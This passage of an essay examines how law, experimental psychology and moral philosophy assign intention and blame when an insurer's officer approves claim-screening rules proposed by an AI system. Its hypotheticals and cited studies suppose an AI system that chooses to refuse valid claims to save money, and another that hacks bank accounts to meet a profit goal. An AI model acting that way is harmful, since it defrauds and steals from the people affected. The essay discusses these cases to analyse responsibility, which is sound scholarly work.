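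The Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Tehran hostages case (1980). On 4 November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, because there was no proof that the militants were acting for the state. Iranian leaders' later congratulations didn't change this. On 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that official approval, together with "the decision to perpetuate" the situation, turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

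Iran was still responsible for failing in its own duty to protect the embassy on the first day. The Court could therefore hold Iran responsible for the whole crisis without finding that it had carried out the original attack.

If the officer learns of the June refusals and writes "good result" in an email, she has only applauded them. If she then turns down the engineer's repair and keeps the rule running, she has done something like what Iran did on 17 November. The comparison is useful because it separates the past refusals from the continuing ones. The words "to the extent that" in Article 11 also allow a state to adopt only part of the conduct, which ratification of a contract usually doesn't allow. Article 11 only covers whose conduct it was, so it doesn't require a finding that the state intended the original conduct. Whether a state's purpose matters depends on the obligation it has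 broken.

### A biased proposal and an unbiased approver

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which the approver apparently had no bad motive. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor and her manager were hostile to his military duties. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning, and the manager later reported that he had broken its terms. The hospital's vice president of human resources relied on the accusation, looked at his file and fired him. Staub sued under a law that prohibits dismissals in which hostility to military service is a motivating factor.

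Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after the fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of the prohibited hostility, intends to bring about a dismissal or similar penalty, and is a proximate cause of it. The vice president's use of her own judgment didn't automatically break the causal connection, and an independent investigation wouldn't either if it relied on the biased report. The employer might avoid liability if its investigation led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased action.

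An AI proposal resembles the supervisors' reports in that an approver who relies on it can pass on its faults without sharing or knowing about them. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court likewise considered the score that largely determined the later human step, not just the step itself. But *Staub* also requires a prohibited motive and an intention to cause the result, and a system that picks the most profitable of 1,000 rules may have neither.

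*Staub* could apply more easily if a person's hostility shaped the system. Suppose an engineer dislikes disabled claimants and designs the system to propose rules that refuse them. The officer reads an innocent-looking summary and approves the rules. The engineer's motive has then reached the decision through the software and the officer, much as the supervisors' hostility in *Staub* reached the decision there through a personnel file. It shouldn't matter that one intermediary was a machine, although *Staub* concerned supervisors and left open whether the same rule covers co-workers.

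If no person has the prohibited motive, a court would have to decide whether the system's own goal can take its place. On the functional accounts of intention, a system that looks for disabled claimants and replaces any it loses has something quite like an aim. But that isn't *Staub*'s rule, because the Court was looking for the intention of a human agent of the employer. A claimant would do better with a law against unjustified discriminatory effects, which doesn't require a motive. Even where *Staub* applies, a court attributes the intention to the subordinate and holds the employer liable without finding that the approver shared it.

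### When foresight counts as intention

Criminal law often requires proof of a state of mind, so courts have had to decide how to treat people who foresee a harm without wanting it. In the English case of *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill or seriously injure the baby, but murder requires an intention to do one or the other. The House of Lords held that a jury may find that intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realized this. The trial judge had set too low a standard by referring to a "substantial risk", so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

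The Court of Appeal later explained, in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), that foresight of a virtual certainty is evidence of intention rather than intention itself, so a jury may find intention from it but doesn't have to. English law therefore permits a finding of intention where Bratman would find only an expected side effect.

Suppose a statute made it an offence to intentionally withhold money from people with valid claims, and courts applied *Woollin* to it. The officer who reads the summary knows that some valid claims will be refused. If 8,000 of the 10,000 claims are valid, each of those has on average a 5% chance of refusal. The rule is virtually certain to refuse somebody with a valid claim, but Keller will probably be paid. A jury could therefore find, under Plan A as well as Plan B, that the officer intended to refuse valid claims, but not that she intended to refuse Keller's.

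The US Model Penal Code (1962), which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is aware that it is practically certain to follow. The engineer who designs Plan B to find valid claims therefore acts purposely, while the officer who reads either summary acts knowingly. The Code's terms match the difference between intending and foreseeing much better than *Woollin* does, but many offences require only knowledge or recklessness, so the officer may be guilty without a finding of purpose.

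An officer who leaves the summary unread generally has neither state of mind about the refusals. The Code makes an exception for existing facts. Awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the officer actually believes it doesn't. This resembles the willful blindness rule but doesn't require deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The exception could cover an officer who strongly suspects that the rule already contains a test for refusing valid claims, but not one who trusts the system completely.

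### Making the fault the company's

These tests attribute a state of mind to the officer, but not to the insurer. Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, if an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that fault to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the board or through a high managerial agent, someone senior enough for her conduct to represent company policy. If they rely on such an agent, the company can defend itself by proving that it took proper care to prevent the offence.

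Prosecutors can also rely on the company's culture. They can show that it encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code's definition of culture includes a rule or course of conduct in one part of the business. This resembles Bant's Systems Intentionality but goes further in one way, because a company can acquire a fault element, such as intention, by failing to build the right culture. Such a failure may deserve punishment, but it is strange to call it an intention. Section 12.3 attributes intention to the company without requiring proof that the company aimed at anything.

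The culture route could establish the insurer's fault for Plan B even if the officer never read the plan. If managers had accepted one-line summaries for years and ignored complaints from valid claimants, prosecutors would not need to prove that the officer knew about this rule. They would still need to show that someone committed the physical part of the offence, because the Code attributes that part to a company through an employee, agent or officer. If software sent every refusal, prosecutors might have to argue that the officer committed the physical part by putting the rule into force.

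The United Kingdom's rule depends more on an individual's guilt. English courts had generally looked for the "directing mind and will" of a company, which made it hard to convict large companies whose boards delegate most decisions. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organization is guilty of a listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in decisions about how to manage them. The officer in charge of claims at an insurer could well be one. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, was written to extend the senior manager rule to criminal offences generally.

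Her approval is not enough to convict the insurer under this rule. She must commit the offence herself, with the state of mind it requires. If she knows how Plan B works and arranges for valid claimants to receive letters falsely stating that their claims don't qualify, she might be guilty of fraud, which is on the list. The insurer would then be guilty too. If she signs without reading and believes the letters are accurate, she lacks the dishonesty that fraud requires, and the insurer is not guilty through her. The rule bases the company's guilt on the manager's intention and requires no separate finding about what the company intended.

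### The insurer's officer under each test

In each row of the table, the rest of the offence or claim is assumed to be proved. In the rows for ratification and Article 11, an officer learns of the rule after someone else has started it. In the other rows, she approves it in advance.

| Test | She reads the summary | She signs unread | Where the law looks for intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The insurer is probably bound | Possibly bound, if she knows she is approving blind | Nowhere; she must know and choose |
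| *Praprotnik*, by analogy | Plan A: decision and basis. Plan B: decision only | Decision only | In the reasons that the policymakers approve |
| Article 11, by analogy | Adopted if she decides to keep the rule going | Doubtful, since she acknowledges nothing | Nowhere; the test concerns whose conduct it is |
| *Staub* | Liable if a subordinate's prohibited motive produced the proposal | The same | In the subordinate |
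| *Woollin* | A jury may find that she intended the refusals | No | In the approver, through what she foresaw |
| Model Penal Code | Knowledge, but not purpose | Usually neither | In the approver's purpose, separately from her knowledge |
| Australian section 12.3 | Fault attributed if she is senior enough and permitted the offence | Possible through company culture | In the company, by attribution |
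| UK senior-manager rule | Guilty if she commits the offence | Not through her, if the offence requires knowledge | In the senior manager |

Only *Praprotnik* distinguishes between the two officers who read the summary, because only its test depends on whether the approver accepted the proposal's reasons. Under most of the other tests, the same knowledge leads to the same result under both plans. The officer who signed without reading is best protected under tests that require her to have a guilty state of mind herself. She has much less protection under *Kristensen*, where she may have accepted the risk of not knowing, and under *Staub*, where her ignorance is part of how the subordinate's motive takes effect.

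## How people judge approvals of this kind

If Ms Keller's case went to a jury, the jurors would have to decide what the insurer did intentionally, probably without a theory of intention to guide them. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people make such judgments, and their best-known experiment is about an approval.

### A chairman approves a programme

In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story in which someone brought a company chairman a plan that would increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman said he didn't care about harming the environment and only wanted the profit. He approved the plan, and it harmed the environment. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports that 82% of participants said he had harmed the environment intentionally.

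Other participants read the same story, except that the plan would help the environment. The chairman again said that he cared only about profit. Of this group, 77% said that he had not helped the environment intentionally. Participants were also much more willing to blame him for the harm than to praise him for the benefit. Philosophers call this difference in judgments about good and bad side effects the Knobe effect.

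The chairman has much the same role as the insurer's officer. Other people devise the plan, and he approves it knowing what it will do, though he could stop it. The harm adds nothing to the profit, so his plan resembles Plan A. He would have approved a harmless plan that made as much money, which suggests he didn't intend the harm. Most people nevertheless said he caused it intentionally.

Knobe's experiment had only 78 participants. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues repeated it with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population and found an even larger difference. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, compared with 7.5% of those who read about the benefit. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 5.2 for blame and 2.4 for praise.

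The minority of 110 people who said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still rated his blame at 3.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.3 among those who said he had. An officer who convinced everyone that she hadn't refused the claims intentionally could therefore expect less blame, but still a fair amount.

She also couldn't count on other managers to judge her more leniently. After adjusting for other characteristics, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that managers were 4.6 percentage points more likely than non-managers to call the harm intentional, and 6 points less likely to call the benefit intentional. First-generation immigrants were about 10 points less likely than other Germans to call the harm intentional, and about 10 points more likely to call the benefit intentional. These comparisons were exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics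 tested, so they need confirmation from other samples.

### From a chairman to a company

Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, tested whether people judge organizations the same way. In Experiment 1a, they replaced the chairman with a board that gave the same reply. The 65 participants rated from 0 to 8 how far they agreed that the board had harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and 5 or more counted as agreement. Almost everyone who read about the harm agreed. In Experiment 1b, with 75 different people, everyone who read about the harm gave the board at least 5 out of 8 for blame, but 58% of those who read about the benefit gave it 4 or less for praise.

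Participants might have been thinking of the individual directors, especially since the board said "we". For Experiment 2a, Michael and Szigeti removed the board's reply. In the new version, every member personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed and the board decided to go ahead. Three-quarters of the people who read about the harm still said the board had caused it intentionally. In Experiment 3, the chairman of the board announced the decision, which gave participants a particular person to think about, but this made little difference to their judgments of the board.

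The story in Experiment 4 had no board. Data suggested that a programme would increase ACME Inc.'s profits but harm the environment, and the company adopted it in line with its business policies. Nobody in the story made the decision or expressed an opinion about it. Of the 101 people who read this version, 87.2% said that ACME had harmed the environment intentionally, and 91.1% blamed the company.

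The table shows how many participants called each effect intentional.

| Experiment | Who approved | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe | Chairman who doesn't care | 82% | 23% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues | Chairman who doesn't care | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Michael and Szigeti, 1a | Board that doesn't care | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| Michael and Szigeti, 2a | Board whose members all objected | 75.9% | 22.9% |
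| Michael and Szigeti, 3 | Board whose chairman announces the decision | 77.6% | 31.1% |
| Michael and Szigeti, 4 | Company with no named decision-maker | 87.2% | 43.8% |

The gap between harm and benefit is 76 percentage points in Experiment 1a but only 43 in Experiment 4, mainly because more people said ACME helped intentionally. One possible reason is that ACME, unlike the board, never says it doesn't care, so readers may have assumed it welcomed the benefit. This explanation is tentative because the stories differ in other ways and Experiment 1a was small, but it is a reason not to assume that people would judge a conscientious officer exactly as they judge Knobe's chairman.

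All of these stories also mention the side effect before the decision. Even in Experiment 4, the company has data predicting the harm. The results are therefore much better evidence about an officer who reads the summary than about one who signs without opening it. In Plan B unread, nobody at the insurer knows that the saving comes from valid claims, so people might be less willing to say that the insurer refused those claims intentionally.

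### Do people judge the board or its members?

Michael and Szigeti conclude from their results that ordinary people are "collectivists", meaning that they regard some groups as agents in their own right. In Experiment 2b, their most direct test of this, they told 411 people about a board whose three named members either all supported the programme or all opposed it. In both cases, the board's decision procedure gave the members' personal views no influence. The programme went ahead in line with company policy, much as a rule might take effect after 30 days whatever the insurer's officer thought of it.

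Participants rated the board and its members separately. They agreed more strongly that the board had acted intentionally when the programme was harmful (an average of 7.0 out of 8) than when it was helpful (4.6). Michael and Szigeti found that this difference remained after they took account of how each participant had rated the members, and concluded that people were not simply adding up their judgments of three individuals.

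The members' opposition did make some difference. Averaged over the harmful and helpful programmes, the ratings were as follows.

| | Members supported it | Members opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The board acted intentionally | 6.00 | 5.61 |
| The members acted intentionally | 6.01 | 5.08 |
| Blame or praise for the board | 6.19 | 6.22 |
| Blame or praise for the members | 5.92 | 5.22 |

The members' opposition to the programme slightly reduced their own blame but not the board's. The small effect on their own blame is surprising, since the procedure had given their views no influence. Perhaps participants thought the members should have resigned or changed the procedure, or didn't believe that three directors could be so powerless. People may likewise disbelieve an officer who says she objected to the rule but had no power to stop it.

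Other researchers later repeated Experiment 2b with 650 people in the United States. They found the same difference between harmful and helpful programmes but doubted that most people are collectivists. The members' opposition lowered the board's average rating for acting intentionally from 5.8 to 4.5, a much larger drop than in the original. If people think of a board as an agent separate from its members, it is hard to see why the members' private objections should affect ratings of the board so much. Nearly half the participants also gave the board and its members the same rating, even when the members had opposed the programme.

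These are good reasons not to say that most people are collectivists, but neither is decisive. Someone who thinks of the board as a single agent might treat its members' objections as a sign that the board was reluctant. The same participants also rated the board and its members on very similar questions, so some may have repeated an answer to be consistent. The safest conclusion is that most people are willing to say that an organization caused harm intentionally, but differ over whether they mean the organization itself or the people in it.

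The same researchers repeated Experiment 4 with 289 people and asked what ACME knew. Participants agreed more strongly that it knew it was harming the environment (6.8 out of 8) than that it knew it was helping (6.0), although the company had the same kind of data in both stories. In a dispute about what the officer saw, people who say she "must have known" about the refusals may likewise be influenced by how bad the refusals were, as well as by the evidence that she read the summary.

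### Would people excuse an officer who was sorry?

Knobe's chairman is easy to condemn because he says he doesn't care. Suppose instead that the officer reads the summary of Plan A, signs it, and writes beside her signature that she is sorry about the 400 refusals and has looked for a better rule. Whether people would say she refused the claims intentionally depends on why they say the chairman caused harm intentionally, and researchers disagree about that.

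Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgment is part of how people decide whether someone acted intentionally. If only the badness of the outcome matters, the officer's regret makes no difference, because 400 people lose their money either way. But Knobe later proposed that people compare someone's attitude with the one they would expect her to have. We expect people to be at least somewhat against harming the environment and in favour of helping it, so the chairman's indifference seems too favourable to the harm and not favourable enough to the benefit. The officer is reluctant to refuse valid claims, as we would expect, so on this account fewer people should say that she refused them intentionally.

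Edouard Machery explains the effect without appealing to morality. He thinks people see the harm as a cost the chairman knowingly accepts to get the profit, and regard accepting a cost as intentional. In his example, a man who wants the largest smoothie learns that it now costs a dollar more, says he doesn't care, and buys it. People readily say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If the drink instead comes with a free special cup, they are less ready to say that he got the cup intentionally.

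This explanation applies most easily to the regretful officer. Someone who regrets a drawback has noticed it and accepted it anyway, so her note would even be evidence that she refused the claims intentionally. It also fits Rozeboom's view that deciding means becoming willing to bear the drawbacks one has considered. It fits Knobe's chairman less well, because he doesn't regard damage to the environment as a drawback. Machery can reply that the participants regard it as one, but then their own values are affecting their answers again.

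Chandra Sripada thinks people ask whether an outcome fits the agent's deeper values. The chairman puts profit first and has no concern for the environment, so the harm fits his values and the benefit doesn't. The refusals conflict with the values of an officer who cares about claimants, so Sripada's explanation gives her the best chance of an excuse. A critic could answer that her signature showed which of her values came first. This explanation applies to ACME only if a company's business policies can count as its values, which French would probably accept.

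Some philosophers suspect that people let blame distort their judgment. Others, whom Michael and Szigeti mention without taking sides, suggest that the effect may be about language, perhaps because "intentionally harmed" sounds more natural than "intentionally helped". If so, we could learn little from the results about how people understand the chairman's mind or the officer's.

Different people may also reach the same answer in different ways. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue that one explanation is very unlikely to cover everyone, because the effect varies between groups and some people don't show it at all. So the officer should expect her note to persuade only some people. Machery's explanation seems the most plausible for an approver who has read and weighed the figures, because her job is to decide which costs the insurer should accept.

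### Sharing a decision with an AI system

Several experiments published in 2026 examined how people assign responsibility when a human and an AI system act together. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when a system limits their choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, the participant saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

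Participants with only one action felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with more. Whether they had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants with one action could still refuse it, so their position was much like that of someone who can only approve or reject a proposal. But refusing wouldn't have saved the drone, and they refused in only about 3% of decisions. The officer has a real alternative, because if she rejects the new screening rule, the insurer can keep using the old one. She might feel less responsible because the system gave her only one proposal, but that wouldn't make her less responsible.

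People may hold someone more responsible for a mistake because that person worked with an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, none preregistered, with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. The story left it unclear which member was at fault. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale, and in some versions they imagined being that human.

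| Experiment | Participants | Rating with an AI partner | Rating with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant imagines being the human | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: someone else, serious harm | 602 in both versions | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: someone else, minor harm | | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: participant imagines being the human | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: someone else | 601 in both versions | 64.1 | 55.1 |
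| 4: participant imagines being the human | | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Participants rated the human as more responsible with an AI partner than with a human one every time, even when they were rating themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants' belief that the AI system had less freedom to act than a human colleague, which led them to shift responsibility to the person. The experiments used imagined mistakes at a bank, but an insurer should not expect people to hold its officer less responsible because an AI system drafted its rules.

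*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. In its first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking into bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed the system more than the user (78 against 45), and also rated it as more of a cause (80 against 42) and better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38).

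Carro and Lagnado then recruited 159 people and varied who chose the goal and the method. When the user told the system to make money by hacking, participants blamed the user (87) more than the system (47). When the system chose the method, they blamed the system (74) more than the user (50), and the result was almost the same when the system chose the goal as well. A further experiment with 160 people reversed the roles, so that the AI system asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts. The human's blame rose to 94, about 20 points more than the system had received for the same choice.

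The two sets of results are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person with an AI partner to a person with a human partner, in a case where the cause of the mistake was unclear. Carro and Lagnado compared the person with the AI system in a story that specifies who did what. People can blame a system for choosing an illegal method and still hold its human partner more responsible than they would if that partner had worked with another human. Both sets of results also suggest that people expect more of a human than of an AI system in the same role.

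In Plan B, the officer wants to save money and the system decides to do so by refusing valid claims. This resembles the story in which the AI system chooses to hack. People would probably put much of the blame on the system if the officer had only given it a target. But she also approves the system's proposal, which the user in the experiment never does. If she has read that the rule will refuse 400 valid claims, she is closer to the user who asked for the hacking, although she still doesn't know that the refusals produce the saving.

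People may also blame a user less when the AI system is described as several parts. In another experiment with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, her blame fell from 50 to 28, although she had done the same thing. In a separate experiment, adding a developer who had skipped security tests also reduced the user's blame. An insurer could therefore make its officer look less responsible by describing the vendor, the model and the software in detail. Anyone judging the case should ask what the officer knew and could have stopped, since the number of components changes neither.

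None of these experiments puts a person in exactly the officer's position. No AI system advises anyone in the stories that Knobe, Michael and Szigeti, and Schmidt-Petri and colleagues used. Instead, a human makes the proposal or the company simply has data. The three sets of experiments with AI systems measure judgments of responsibility, blame or causation, but not of whether the human caused the harm intentionally. Researchers could easily give Knobe's chairman an AI adviser and see whether the answers changed. The results on teams suggest that people might judge him more harshly, and the hacking results suggest that they might put more of the blame on the adviser.

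### What these judgments can show about intention

Michael and Szigeti asked participants whether a group had harmed the environment "intentionally", and they describe the results as evidence that people attribute intentions to groups. But according to Bratman, a person can harm something intentionally without intending the harm. So most people can be right that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally even if he did not aim to harm it.

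The answer options also limit what we can learn. The German participants could say only yes or no. Someone who thought the chairman had caused the harm knowingly, but not on purpose, had to either call it intentional or give an answer that might sound like an excuse. Offering "knowingly" as a separate option would help.

A more serious problem with using these answers as evidence of intention is that the chairman wants profit and doesn't care about the environment in both stories. Yet the share of Germans who say he acted intentionally differs by 83 percentage points depending on whether the side effect is bad or good. Sripada can reply that the harm fits the chairman's values and the benefit doesn't, so people are still responding to something about his mind. But an outcome can fit a person's values even if they aren't trying to bring it about.

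The experiments are better evidence about how a jury would use the word "intentionally" if a judge left it undefined. They suggest that many jurors would apply it to the insurer under Plan A, although the refusals contribute nothing to the saving. They also show that people will use the word about a company even when nobody running it is malicious. Michael and Szigeti accept that ordinary people could be wrong about groups, but they point out that philosophers who think only individuals can act now have to explain why people so readily talk as if companies could. Velasquez can explain this, since he thinks such talk only describes companies as if they had intentions.

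An experimenter could test whether people distinguish what the insurer intended from what it did intentionally by adding an offer from the engineer to stop the refusals. The insurer would accept the offer in one version and reject it to keep the money in the other. Participants would say whether the insurer had refused the valid claims intentionally, and separately whether refusing them was part of what it was trying to do. If people distinguish the two as Bratman does, the insurer's response to the offer should affect the second answer much more than the first.

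## What remains if the outcome was approved but not intended

Suppose a tribunal has read the insurer's minutes, seen how it responded to the engineer's repair, and concluded that the insurer knew about the 400 refusals and accepted them but did not intend them. Ms Keller is still €1,000 short, and the insurer still owes her the money because her policy covers valid claims whatever anyone intended. But the finding may affect how badly the insurer wronged her and who deserves blame.

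### Why intention might matter

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional reason to think the finding changes a good deal. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) describes the doctrine as sometimes allowing a person to cause a bad effect while pursuing a good end, provided she doesn't intend the effect as an end or a means and it is unavoidable and proportionate.

The doctrine rules out Plan B for anyone who understands the plan, however much it saves, because the refusals are the means of saving money. Plan A passes that test but could fail the others. If an engineer can stop the refusals without reducing the saving, they are avoidable. If she can't, someone still has to explain why cheaper handling justifies keeping €1,000 from each of 400 people who are entitled to it. So even under double effect, the insurer isn't cleared just because it foresaw the refusals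 without intending them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson objects that the doctrine makes people examine their own intentions when they should examine the situation. If the officer asks a colleague whether she may sign, it would be odd for him to answer that it depends on what she hopes to achieve, because she should be considering the claimants and the money. McMahan replies that someone who wants to act permissibly usually hasn't formed her intention until she has settled what she may do, so she has no intention to examine yet. But a person who already has a purpose, such as an engineer who wants to take money from valid claimants, can ask whether he may act on it and be told that he may not.

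Another objection is that Keller loses the same amount either way, so the insurer's intention gives her no extra ground for complaint. McMahan answers with a hypothetical case. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and a bystander could save him only by breaking several of her own bones, so morality doesn't require her to. She realizes that the innocent man's organs could save several other people, but that the murderer might damage them, so she shoots the innocent man first. He is no worse off, because he would have died anyway, yet it seems clear that it is wrong to shoot him. If it matters whether she kills him or lets him die, even though he loses nothing by it, then it may also matter whether someone intends a harm or only foresees it.

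This is a good reply to philosophers who think killing is worse than letting die but that intention is irrelevant, though it doesn't work against those who reject both distinctions. McMahan defends the relevance of intention by arguing that it explains many firm moral convictions at once, such as the belief that terrorism is worse than a justified military attack that kills as many bystanders. He concedes that he might not have made intention relevant if he were designing morality from scratch, and that double effect is probably now a minority view among moral philosophers. Most of the convictions he relies on concern killing. People are less sure what to think about a company that cuts costs, so his argument gives weaker support to a sharp moral difference between Plan A and Plan B.

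### Enoch's argument about the state

David Enoch's *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) argues that, whatever the distinction is worth for individuals, it has no intrinsic moral weight for what states do. An official's intention could still matter indirectly, for example as evidence of what she will do next. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The most promising defences of the distinction concern the agent's own will. A person who intends a harm lets it guide her, and morality may ask her not to, even when the results would be better.
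2. The distinction also limits what a person has to answer for. She has her own life to lead, and could hardly do so if every foreseeable effect of her choices were as much her business as her aims.
3. A state has no life of its own to protect in this way. It exists to look after the people its policies affect, so the predictable effects of those policies are its business.
4. The reasons for giving the distinction weight therefore don't apply to the state. If its officials relied on the distinction anyway, they would be keeping their own hands clean at the public's expense.

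Suppose a minister closes a hospital ward to save money, knowing that 20 more patients will die each year. Saying that she didn't intend their deaths would be a poor defence, because preventing such deaths is much of her department's job. We can accept this argument and still believe that states have intentions.

A critic could point to discrimination. If one government closes a polling station to save money and another closes an identical one to stop a minority from voting, the second seems to do something worse, even if the same people lose their vote. Enoch's defender could say that the second government is likely to find other ways of stopping them, so its purpose is evidence of what it will do next. That explains part of the difference, but the second closure also seems to insult the voters in a way the first doesn't.

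Companies resemble states in some respects. An insurer, for example, has no private life and makes policies that affect thousands of people. But unlike a state, it may pursue its own projects and has no general duty to look after everyone. A supermarket may open a branch knowing that a nearby grocer will probably close, but many people would judge it differently if it sold at a loss in order to ruin him. The distinction between intended and foreseen harm may therefore still matter somewhat in how companies treat competitors and strangers, and the third step of Enoch's argument doesn't carry over to those cases.

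It does apply to the insurer's own customers. They pay premiums so that the insurer will look after their valid claims, so it is responsible for wrongful refusals, just as the minister is responsible for the deaths. "We foresaw it but didn't intend it" is therefore a weak reply to Keller, though it would be a reasonable one to a repair shop that loses work because the insurer is paying fewer claims.

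### What the refusal means to the claimant

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) offers a way to accept much of this without treating the two plans as morally the same. In his view, an agent's intention usually does not directly affect whether her act is permissible, but it does affect the act's meaning, or the significance her reasons have for the people involved.

According to McMahan, Scanlon argues that permissibility concerns the options a person can choose between, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. Scanlon imagines a woman who saves a man she hates, only to keep his heir, her political opponent, from spending the inheritance on a campaign. Saving him is obviously permissible, although her reason isn't admirable. McMahan replies that her reason isn't wrongful either, so the case doesn't show that people may act for wrongful reasons. He adds that someone who could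 easily save a stranger but sees no reason to do so still acts wrongly by letting the stranger die, even if that person can't choose to see the stranger's need as a reason.

McMahan's replies leave the question of permissibility open, but they don't count against what Scanlon says about meaning. Under Plan A, an insurer writing honestly to Keller would say that it knew its rule would make mistakes like hers and accepted them to save on handling. Under Plan B, if it intended the refusals, it would say that it was looking for people like her because it wanted their money. She would have good reason to respond differently to the second letter, for instance by distrusting every later letter from the company. This difference in meaning also explains the insult to the voters.

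This seems the best account of what the finding changes in the insurer's case. The insurer has no right to refuse valid claims under either plan, so its intention matters mainly for what Keller can conclude about how it regards her. A finding that it only foresaw her loss rules out that it aimed to harm her, but not that it considered her loss minor compared with what it gained.

### Helping with someone else's wrong

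The officer may also be at fault for what she helped bring about. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or joining in the act. She need only have contributed while she knew, or could and should have known, both that she might be contributing to someone's act and that the act was wrong. Her complicity is worse if she also approves of the wrong or shares its purpose.

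If an engineer deliberately designed Plan B to take money from valid claimants, the officer who reads the summary meets this condition. She knows that her signature will lead to refusals of valid claims, and she doesn't need to know that the refusals produce the saving. An officer who signs without reading it may meet the condition too, because she could and should have read one line. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, explains that people who take on someone else's plan may adopt it eagerly, accept it or merely comply. The officer who counts the refusals as an advantage is therefore more to blame than the one who signs to clear her queue, even if they contribute equally.

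Complicity requires another wrongdoer, and an AI system that isn't a moral agent can't do wrong. If such a system devised the plan by itself, nobody can be its accomplice. The officer could still be complicit in a wrong by the insurer if organizations can act wrongly in their own right. If they can't, she isn't an accomplice, but the wrong may be her own because she put the rule into force.

The insurer would usually be the main wrongdoer. It could be an accomplice if it bought the system knowing that a software vendor had rigged it to refuse valid claims.

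Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity, though wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Suppose the board will adopt a rule that refuses 900 valid claims unless the officer signs the one that refuses 400. By signing, she spares 500 people. She may be right to sign, but the other 400 can still ask her what she did to find a better rule.

McMahan's view of military command suggests a limit to what an approver is responsible for. He thinks people in authority are generally responsible for what their subordinates do but not for their subordinates' motives, so a commander may send a pilot with wicked aims on a mission that is justified anyway. Similarly, the officer needn't reject a sound rule just because the engineer who proposed it dislikes claimants. But this limit doesn't excuse an approver who knows how Plan B works, because the engineer's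 aim determines which claims the rule refuses and how he will adjust it next month.

### Taking a chance with other people's claims

Recklessness, in its ordinary moral sense, is knowingly taking a serious risk with other people's interests without a good enough reason. A person can be reckless without intending to harm anyone. The term best fits an officer who signs a decision without reading it, knowing that it might be harmful.

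Suppose an officer approves a rule without reading its one-line summary, thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that it will refuse 400 valid claims a month, worth €1,000 each. The expected loss to claimants is €40,000 a month, and no ordinary reason for skipping the summary could justify that risk. If the possibility of refusals never crossed her mind, she was at most negligent, meaning that she failed to take the care she should have. An officer who reads the summary knows that people will lose money, so the question is whether anything justified accepting that loss.

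The insurer can be at fault for how it set up the approvals. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, agrees with Marcus Schulzke that commanders who use autonomous weapons can be to blame for giving the weapons inadequate rules or failing to take precautions, even though they don't control each shot. An insurer that gives its officer 40 proposals on a Friday afternoon and ignores complaints from people with valid claims has taken a comparable risk with its customers. Both the insurer and the officer can be at fault. If she had asked for more time and the managers had refused, most of the blame would move to them.

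### Taking responsibility afterwards

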